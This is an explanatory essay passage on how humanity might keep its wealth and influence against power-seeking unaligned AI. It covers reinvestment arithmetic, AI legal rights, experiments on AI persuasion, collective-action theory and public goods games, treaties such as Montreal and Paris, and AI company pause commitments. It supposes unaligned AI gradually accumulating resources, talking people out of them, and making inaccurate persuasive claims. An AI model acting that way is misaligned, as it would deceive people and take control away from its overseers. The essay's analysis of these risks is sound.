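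Limiting competition may not be possible. Those in charge would have to foresee new threats and prevent selection for power among companies, AI systems and factions within the government itself. They would also have to keep their own values from drifting without fixing them permanently, because people need to be able to learn and change their minds.

Controls that succeed in limiting competition could still be worse than the competition they replaced. People who favour more control tend to imagine the controls they would choose, but they might get a tyranny or an incompetent monopoly that crushes newcomers and ends exploration. Carlsmith therefore compares unlimited competition with the controls people would be likely to get. When an audience member said that liberal democracies already restrain capitalism in specific ways, Carlsmith agreed that his own first answer was similarly undramatic,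 which was to find the right mix of freedom and control.

Robin Hanson, who argued that shared law could protect people's savings, is more hostile to limiting competition. He thinks present-day values are changing quickly in ways that harm the societies that hold them, because those societies face too little competition. A world government that enforced these values would therefore protect something neither stable nor successful. He would try to preserve what is unusual about modern civilisation, such as open inquiry, by combining it with institutions that compete well, above all capitalism. This depends on the good things not making a society much less competitive, and Carlsmith is worried about the ones that do.

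A civilisation that limited its own competition might also meet aliens that hadn't limited theirs. Carlsmith accepts that the civilisation would then probably lose or be drawn into wasteful arms races, but he guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

### Is ordinary spending a handicap?

People can lose ground even to a rival that isn't a power maximiser. They want holidays and comfortable homes as well as influence over the distant future, while an AI that wants only that influence can invest everything it has. Suppose the AI holds 1 unit of the world's resources and people hold 99. If people invest a tenth of theirs, they invest 9.9 units against the AI's 1, which gives the AI about 9% of long-run influence. Christiano expected this kind of loss to happen only once.

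He is right if people put the 9.9 units into a fund and never spend from it, because both funds then grow equally fast. He is wrong if people spend part of their returns every year and their spending keeps up with their wealth. With a yearly return of 30%, an AI that reinvests everything grows by 30%, while people who reinvest half grow by 15%. Starting from 1% against 99%, the AI draws level after

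$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.30/1.15)} \approx 37 \text{ years}$$

By then people are almost 190 times as rich as when they started. The AI takes nearly two centuries to catch up if people reinvest 90% of their returns, or if they reinvest half but the yearly return is only 5%.

How fast people's spending grows turns out to matter more than how much they spend at first. Let $W_0$ be their starting wealth, $c_0$ their spending in the first year, $r$ the yearly return and $g$ the yearly growth of their spending. If $g$ is less than $r$, the part of their starting wealth that they never have to spend is

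$$W_0 - \frac{c_0}{r-g}$$

This part grows as fast as the AI's fund, so comparing the two gives the AI's eventual share. In the example, people start with 99 units, earn 29.7 in the first year and spend half of that.

| Yearly growth in people's spending | Starting wealth they never spend | AI's eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.5 units | about 2% |
| 10% | 24.75 units | about 4% |
| 15% | none | approaches 100% |

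If people's wants level off, the loss is small and happens only once. But if their wants grow as much as their wealth, their share of total wealth falls to almost nothing, even though they live better every year.

### How people save now

Economists have found evidence both that people save a larger share of their income as they get richer and that they don't. In the 1940s Simon Kuznets found that Americans had saved a roughly constant share of national income since 1869, although they had become much richer. Yet at any one time, richer households save a larger share than poorer ones. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in 2004 that American saving rates ranged, on some measures, from under 5% of income in the poorest fifth to over 40% in the richest twentieth. James Duesenberry explained the contrast by suggesting that people judge what they need by what their neighbours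 have. If he was right, people will keep wanting more as everyone gets richer. Other economists explain it without such comparisons, for example by arguing that people with unusually high incomes save more because they don't expect those incomes to last.

Many people keep some wealth until they die. In 2007 Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton estimated that three quarters of elderly single Americans wanted to leave a bequest. They expected about four fifths of the wealth of all elderly single Americans to pass to heirs, but attributed only about half of that to a wish to leave a bequest. Much of the rest was probably savings against illness or a long old age. Bequests are also weak evidence of concern for the distant future, because parents usually have particular children in mind and the heirs may spend the money.

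Even patient institutions spend returns that Christiano's AI would reinvest. Norway's fiscal rule lets the government spend about 3% of its oil fund each year, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. This preserves the fund for future generations but leaves almost none of the real return to reinvest. If an AI earned the same return and spent nothing, its wealth would grow faster than the fund every year.

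Not everyone has to save, though. Suppose that the owners of one twentieth of human wealth reinvest everything and everyone else spends all their returns. The savers start with 4.95 units against the AI's 1, and their wealth grows just as fast, so people end up with about 83% of the total. Nearly all of that human share belongs to those few savers or their heirs.

Christiano also thought that a majority might recover its loss by taxing those who save. In the 37-year example, a tax of half the AI's returns would cut its growth to 15%, the same as people's. The tax would be easiest to collect early, because it would take only 0.15% of the world's resources in the first year, and the AI would later be richer and better able to resist. A tax on all savers would be simpler, but it would also fall on the people who were keeping up with the AI, so it would help only if governments invested much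 of the revenue. A tax on unaligned AI alone would require governments to know which AI systems were pursuing aims of their own.

### Would people let AI systems own things?

An AI that can't legally own anything may find it harder to save. Surveys suggest that most people would refuse to give AI systems legal rights, though a large minority would agree. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues found in a 2023 survey that 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences, and 69% supported a ban on building it. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter reported in 2021 that about a third of the Americans they surveyed would grant legal personhood to sentient AI if it existed. In 2020, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 internet users about 11 possible rights for future AI and robots. Most respondents viewed the rights unfavourably,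 except for protection from cruelty, which they supported.

These answers are only a rough guide to views on AI owning property. The American surveys asked about AI with feelings, whereas Salib and Goldstein's proposals don't depend on AI having feelings. People may also change their minds once they have worked with AI systems for years. In Lima's experiment, respondents became more favourable after reading about other non-human entities that have rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 moved the other way, passing laws against recognising AI as a legal person. But even if most countries refused, an AI that could own a company in one country might invest through it in others.

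### Can AI talk people out of their resources?

Two of the failures on Christiano's list involve persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, that tested whether AI systems persuade better than skilled people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. From the change in ratings, the researchers subtracted the change they saw after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

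| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The best performers could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly did better than the average AI.

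AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each group was. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also point to facts as the main cause, including tests on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to each person adds much.

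These results support Carlsmith's worry about scruples in one respect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. An honest persuader therefore gained no advantage from its honesty. Whether honesty is also a disadvantage depends on whether a liar can produce more claims. An AI that knows plenty of true facts might not need to lie.

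The experiments don't show that it is easier to persuade people of bad values than good ones. They compared AI with people, whereas people with aligned AI could use it to argue back or check claims. The company that supplies both sides' AI might then matter most, since it could decide which positions its systems will argue for.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An election campaign would therefore have to keep talking to voters to maintain the effect, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

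A persuader who wants money only has to succeed once. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give, but the charity still had the first gift. The stakes were tiny and the cause was good, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would sign away their savings.

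### Resources given away, and values that change

People may also give resources to AI by mistake. Dai thought that unaligned systems would exploit the errors of people whose own AI defers to them. Christiano replied that he was particularly concerned about people handing resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Handing over resources would be much worse than spending them. If people hold 99 units and the AI holds 1, spending half of the people's units raises the AI's share from 1% to about 2%, while giving that half to the AI raises its share to just over 50%.

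People have already made small gifts of this sort. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. He could easily afford it, and the bot's human creator was still involved, so the gift posed little risk to anyone's future. But nobody had to deceive him, and a law against theft wouldn't have prevented the gift.

Dai also doubted that the loss from caring too little about the future would happen only once, because people's values can be inconsistent over time. Someone may sincerely plan every year to start saving the next year. She could ask her AI to lock the money away, but she may ask for it back a year later. If the AI does what she wants at each moment, she never saves. Dai argued that even a single loss could matter a great deal if people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the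 long run.

Sometimes people keep the resources but their values change. Christiano considered this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed. A 16th-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future was unlikely to get them, however rich he was, because later generations would want other things. If he instead thought his descendants would be wiser and should decide for themselves, he only had to help civilisation survive.

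Christiano was mostly inclined to let the next generation's values replace ours, since present values exist because many earlier generations gave way to their successors. He was also open to the idea that later generations will be more right than we are. He worried about a tenth as much about this change between generations as about other kinds of value drift, but he found it much less clear when he should extend the same sympathy to AI. People who accept such changes in their children also avoid much of the burden Carlsmith had in mind, because they don't have to work to keep their descendants' values fixed.

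In 2019 Christiano thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to hand over to a new generation at all. He was more worried about AI arriving late, because genetic engineering, or technology and culture acting together, could then change what people want so much that he would be less willing to leave the future to them.

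## What theory and experiments say about large groups acting together

People who all want to keep their resources may still fail to defend them, because each would rather leave the defense to others. In the best-known account of this free-rider problem, *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or rewards each member separately for helping. This holds, he argued, even if they all agree on what that interest is and how to achieve it.

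In a small group, each member receives a larger fraction of what the group gains, so contributing is more likely to be worthwhile. Members notice when someone stops contributing and may stop in response, which gives each of them a reason to continue. They can also find one another and reach an agreement more easily than members of a large group can.

Olson thought this explained how a small industry can win a tariff at the expense of millions of consumers, even under majority rule. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He judged business as a whole, which is a large group, to be much less effective. It failed to stop the spread of welfare programmes and progressive taxes, even though single industries won tax loopholes. Wealth alone can't explain that difference, although business as a whole also faced better organised opponents,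 such as labour unions, on the broader issues.

An unaligned AI that acts as a single agent is the extreme case of a small group. It keeps everything it gains, while the losses are spread across many owners, who must each decide whether resisting is worth it.

### Ninety-nine holders and one threat

Suppose a minority will take 1 unit from each of 99 equal holders unless they stop it. Stopping it takes 10 units in total, and each unit spent prevents a tenth of the loss. A holder who spends 1 unit saves the group 9.9 units but only 0.1 of her own, so she is better off spending nothing, whatever the others do. If all 99 reason this way, the minority takes 99 units, even though the group could have stopped it by spending 10.

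Olson gave a general condition for one member to pay the whole cost alone. Let $V$ be what the group gains, $C$ the total cost and $F_i$ the fraction of the gain that goes to member $i$. The member comes out ahead if

$$F_i > \frac{C}{V}$$

Here $F_i$ is 1/99 and $C/V$ is 10/99, so each holder's stake is about a tenth of what would make acting alone worthwhile. But a holder who owned a quarter of everything at risk would save 24.75 units by spending 10, so it would act alone. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

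Inequality can help a group defend itself, though the largest member pays and the others benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of alliances. Large members also tend to buy less protection than the group needs, because they consider only their own losses.

### A contract that binds only if everyone signs

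The 99 holders could write a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. Each would then pay about 0.1 to save 1. A holder who refuses to sign keeps the 0.1 but loses the whole unit, because the refusal cancels the deal. Signing is also safe, since a signer owes nothing if anyone else refuses.

When a critic suggested to Olson that large groups could use such pledges, he replied that the pledges would encourage holdouts. A holder might refuse to sign until the others paid her. If she contributed nothing, the other 98 would still gain 88 units from the deal, so she could demand nearly all of that. Every other holder could do the same, and Olson concluded that they would probably never agree.

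The minority could also create a holdout by credibly promising one holder 2 units if he refuses to sign. He would end up 1 unit ahead, and the minority would still take 97 after paying him. The holders can protect themselves by requiring fewer signatures.

| Signatures required | Cost to each signer | Holders who can ride free | Refusals that block the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
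| 90 | 0.11 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 49 | 50 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 88 | 89 |

A lower requirement makes blackmail and bribery harder, but it brings back the free-rider problem, because everyone would prefer that others sign. If exactly 11 holders were willing, each would know that the deal depended on her and would have a reason to sign. Settling who the 11 will be may take long negotiations. The contract also needs a court or some other enforcer, because a signer gains by not paying once the others have paid.

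In 1988, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell used a similar observation to argue against Olson. If the cost of a common good does not rise with the number of people who enjoy it, they wrote, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to contain a few people who care a lot. Eleven such people are easier to find among 990 holders than among 99. This argument seems right for a danger that a few people can remove, such as one reckless laboratory, but it applies much less to a ban on a weapon, which a few sellers outside the ban could defeat.

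Groups can also offer members benefits that outsiders don't get. American farmers who joined the Farm Bureau got priority access to government advisers. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 by 1933. Olson attributed much of the fall to a political backlash that limited what the advisers could do for members, although farm incomes also collapsed in those years. A coalition of AI owners might similarly reserve shared chips or software for those who pay towards the common defence.

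### Punishing those who don't pay

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory experiments, people in groups usually contribute something, at least at first. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports a test of whether groups can sustain these contributions.

In one experiment, 112 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or contribute them to a common project. Each token contributed gave every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 in total, but the contributor lost a net 0.6. Each student would earn 32 tokens a round if all four contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed.

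The students played ten rounds like this, and ten in which they could see each other's contributions and pay to punish each other. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group, while others joined a new one every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
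|---|---|---|
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Punishing is a contribution to the group, so a selfish person would leave it to others. The students punished anyway, even when they would never meet the person they punished again, and Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger. In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. By the last round, they earned about 20% more with punishment if their members had stayed together and 10% more if they had not.

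Selfishness only partly explains why contributions fall when there is no punishment. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, found that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. If everyone gave 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall from 10 tokens in round one to below 4 by round ten.

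Later experiments have made punishment look less reliable. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game in 16 cities and found that in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, people often punished players who had contributed more than they did. In another 2008 study, Nikos Nikiforakis let players retaliate against those who had punished them. Players became less willing to punish, and punishment no longer sustained cooperation.

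*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, covering 360 versions of the game and 7,100 people in groups of 2 to 20. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything, it reduced earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, because it cost more than the extra contributions were worth. A second wave found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which was only just small enough to be explained by chance.

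These averages combine versions with very different results. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could talk predicted the result more than three times as well as any other factor. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. Group size was not among the six best predictors.

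Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results. The academics did no better than the public, and none of the 553 beat a fairly simple statistical model. People who design penalties for AI companies or states will probably get some of them wrong.

### A vote that binds everyone

Contributors in those games benefited from their own contributions, unlike people who save resources for the distant future. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studries the second situation with a game in which five players share a pool of 100 units and can each take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another will follow, and the players gain nothing by leaving it a full pool.

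When each player freely chose how much to take, 68% took 10 units or less. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that reached a second group were still full, and none was full by the fourth. Every pool survived in another 20 games, where the players voted on how much each of them should take and all five received the median of the votes.

A simplified calculation shows why the vote works. Suppose each of five players wants either 10 units or 20, and 68% of players want 10. If they choose freely, the pool survives only if all five want 10, which happens about 15% of the time. If the median vote decides, only three of them must want 10, which happens about 81% of the time. In the experiment, the share of restrained players also rose to 88% under the vote, probably because they no longer feared that others would exploit them. At that share, the pool would survive about 99% of the time.

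Larger groups sharpen this contrast. With 99 such players and a proportionally larger pool, free choice would almost certainly fail and a median vote would almost certainly succeed. But the vote's success depends on most players wanting restraint. If only 40% did, a vote among 99 would be more likely to empty the pool than a vote among five.

The vote also has to bind everyone. Hauser and colleagues ran a version in which the vote bound only three players and the other two could take what they liked. In long games simulated from the players' actual choices, 84% of pools survived after 15 groups when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% did when it bound three.

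The main result has been replicated. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated experiments from 21 papers and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original for 13, including this one.

### Larger and more unequal groups

Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams tested Olson's claim about group size in 1994 by comparing groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. When each token contributed returned 0.3 to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the smaller ones. This counts against the idea that people contribute less merely because a group is large. But at that rate, a token contributed in a group of 100 produces a total of 30 tokens, compared with 1.2 in a group of four, whereas Olson was mainly concerned with cases in which each member's share of the benefit shrinks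 as the group grows.

Both cases can arise with a hostile minority. If the minority takes 1 unit from every holder, a holder who spends a unit on defence still saves 0.1 units of their own, however many holders there are. If the minority takes a total of 99 units from 990 holders, that holder saves only 0.01.

A 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues found that inequality made cooperation harder. Groups of six players, with €40 each, had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. If they failed, they had a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left. The experimenters fixed the first three rounds so that in some groups three players had €40 left and three had €28. Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal groups. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to give, seven equal groups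 and six unequal groups succeeded.

With only ten groups of each kind, these differences could easily be due to chance. They also fit Olson's theory better than they seem to. He expected inequality to help when one member gains enough to pay the whole cost, but no player could do that here because the target was three times what any player had. The unequal groups therefore had to agree on how much more the richer players should give. AI owners might have the same argument over a defence that none of them could afford alone.

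### Ostrom's conditions at world scale

Ostrom's main evidence came from real communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations, often without a state or private owner in charge. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check this by counting cows. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that most of the lasting arrangements shared. A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás found good support for these conditions.

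The prospects for advanced AI at world scale vary a great deal from one condition to another.

| Condition | Prospects for advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Partly holds. Large data centres are few and easy to find, but software is easy to copy. |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Likely to fail. A limit written for today's chips may mean little in two years. |
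| Users can take part in changing the rules | Could hold for a few states and companies, but hardly for billions of people. |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Could hold for chips and power use. It is much harder for what the software does. |
| Mild penalties first, heavier ones for repeated offences | Holds for small breaches. Fails if one breach does permanent damage. |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Holds within many countries. Weak between states, which can usually refuse a court. |
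| Freedom to organise without interference from above | Holds for states. Competition law may prevent companies from making agreements. |
| Several layers of organisation, with local bodies inside larger ones | Could hold, since companies, states and international bodies already exist. |

Much of the difficulty comes from the speed of change. In 2003, Ostrom, Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern wrote that shared resources are easier to govern when technology and economic conditions change at a moderate rate. The villagers of Törbel could watch a rule for several summers before changing it, and a bad rule meant losing some grass. AI is changing much faster, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

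In 1999, Ostrom and four colleagues warned against simply scaling up what works in villages. They pointed out that global agreements usually need the consent of every state they bind, which gives holdouts power, and that people have only one planet on which to experiment. Ostrom was still fairly optimistic about arrangements with many layers, in which smaller groups can try different rules and copy the ones that work.

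### From laboratory players to states and companies

Most experiments involve small sums. The online magazine Evonomics notes that Hauser's players were short-term workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Larger stakes don't seem to end cooperation among individuals. In 2012, Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied a British television game in which two contestants each chose to split a prize or try to steal it. The prizes averaged over $20,000, and 53% of contestants chose to split. But they were on television and had just promised each other to split.

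States and companies are groups, and groups are usually less trusting than individuals. A 2003 review of laboratory studies by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally compete harder with each other than individuals do. A company's managers also have a duty to its owners, so the anger that made students punish free riders at their own expense may have less influence on a board. But anger may have more influence on a government or company if its voters or founders are angry enough.

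The number of parties is less of an obstacle. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. These groups are closer in size to Fehr and Gächter's groups of four than to all of humanity, and their members can talk to each other, which Alsobay and colleagues found very important. The experiments are therefore more informative about a deal among a few powerful parties than about billions of owners acting together.

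Experimental results on punishment carry over poorly to cases where the target is strong. Fehr and Gächter's students could lose at most one round's earnings, and they couldn't tell who had punished them. A state that cuts off another's supply of chips is easy to identify, and the target can retaliate, perhaps with force. Nikiforakis's result suggests that many would then prefer not to punish. The students also knew exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas a company can hide a training run or claim to spend more on safety than it does.

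Hauser's vote depended most on laboratory conditions. The experimenters applied the median vote to every player, and nobody could refuse the result or leave the game. States can do both, and Hauser and colleagues compared their partial vote to the Kyoto climate treaty, which bound only some countries. If the 99 holders voted to stop the minority, they would still need someone able to collect 0.1 units from those who voted against it.

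## What agreements among states and among AI companies show

Nobody can make a state contribute to a common effort the way a tax office can make a citizen pay taxes, but states have sometimes managed such efforts anyway. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 covers climate change. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, was never adopted, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tries to stop more states from building nuclear weapons. In 2021, 136 countries agreed on a minimum tax on large multinational companies through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

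| Effort | Parties | Cost of complying | Ease of checking | Penalty for leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 198 | Low, because substitutes existed | Fairly easy | Loss of trade in the chemicals | Use down by about 99% |
| Paris Agreement | 195 until January 2026 | High, but each state sets its own target | Easy for past emissions, impossible for promises | None | Expected warming of 2.8°C, down from 3–3.5°C |
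| Baruch Plan | 12 negotiating, two that mattered | Very high for both | Hard in a closed country | Punishment that no state could veto | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 | Low for most, high for a few | Moderate | None automatic, sanctions likely | Nine nuclear states |
| Minimum tax | 136 in 2021 | Up to 15% of profits | Fairly easy from company accounts | Other countries collect the tax | Forecast of $155–192 billion a year before the American exemption |

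### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and filled spray cans. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost, so the United States, like Olson's largest member, stood to gain from acting alone.

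Other countries had weaker reasons to act, so the treaty encouraged them to join in three ways. It took effect only once at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so early signers did not risk acting alone. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members. Each new member therefore shrank the outsiders' market and made staying out more expensive. Poorer states got ten extra years to comply, and money from a fund into which rich members have paid over $4 billion.

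Some producers still violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the chemical had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Other countries could detect this violation without entering Chinese factories, but they could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

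### Climate pledges without a penalty

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions costs far more than replacing CFCs, because nearly every industry uses fossil fuels. Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement because it let each choose its own target. States must report their progress, but the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish them. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. The United States left the agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

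The agreement has probably done some good. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that states would limit it to 2.3–2.5°C if they kept all their promises. In 2015, expected warming was 3–3.5°C. But solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement. Yearly emissions still reached a record in 2024.

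### Nuclear weapons before and after a rival had them

In June 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, about nine of them. Bernard Baruch, the US representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would inspect all countries, and no state could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

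The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, which would have meant giving up its lead before it could verify that nobody else was building a bomb. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its nuclear project while the United States kept a monopoly. When the United Nations commission voted that December, ten members approved Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended any real chance of agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

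The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little change from most of its members. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The others agreed not to build any, and most had no plans to. International inspectors check that declared nuclear material stays in civilian use. They treat 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a dangerous amount. They can miss what a state doesn't declare, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

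In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. American alliances gave many states protection without bombs of their own, and American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. A state can also leave the treaty with only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have since made it poorer but have not disarmed it.

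Large reductions in existing nuclear weapons came mostly from separate deals between Washington and Moscow. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The last of those deals, New START, expired in February 2026.

### A tax that follows companies abroad

The OECD's minimum tax is the nearest existing attempt at the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel call for. It applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on their profits in each country.

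Suppose a group earns 100 in a tax haven that charges 5%. Ignoring some deductions, it owes another 10 to reach the minimum.

1. The haven can collect the 10 itself.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect it.
3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can divide the 10 among themselves.

The group pays 15 in every case, so a haven that refuses to take part gives up revenue without attracting any companies. The rule works even if countries don't trust one another because, like the Montreal trade ban, it makes staying out unprofitable.

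The minimum tax lets groups exempt profit equal to a percentage of their payroll and physical assets in a country, and that percentage will fall to 5% by 2033. These deductions matter for AI because a company with $100 billion of data centres in a low-tax country could then shield $5 billion of profit a year. The OECD estimated in 2024 that the minimum tax would raise $155–192 billion a year, or 6.5–8.1% of what governments collect from corporate income tax.

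The United States never adopted the scheme. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the third step against American companies. That June, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the second and third steps, and Congress dropped the tax. The 147 countries then in the negotiating group accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, for tax years starting that month or later, and agreed to review its effects by 2029.

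In the example, a haven can still collect 10 from an American group, but if it declines, no other country can. The American government taxes its companies' foreign profits, which was its main argument for the exemption. But it averages those profits across countries, so a company can use high taxes paid in Germany to offset low taxes in a haven. The design left small havens little choice, but it failed to bind the United States, whose participation matters most for taxing AI because the five largest owners of AI computing power are all American.

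### What AI companies have promised one another

Voluntary promises by AI companies look more like the Paris Agreement than the Montreal Protocol. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had made a stronger promise in September 2023, to pause training whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

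The change is reasonable in that a company that stops alone may lose its customers and its influence over the technology to less careful rivals, without making anyone safer. But the new condition works badly if every company adopts it. Suppose three companies are within a few months of one another, and each will pause only if it has a significant lead. None has one, so none pauses, even if all three would prefer to stop together. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, though each company would need a way to check on the others.

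Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to that in September 2026, two months after a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on how fast to advance, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

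Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, since Meta had already chosen to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

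Altman's reply is a small example of conditional cooperation, in which one party's offer makes it easier for another to make one. He matched the least burdensome part of the offer, since a company that lets in evaluators spends some money and gives up some privacy, but one that slows down could lose the market.

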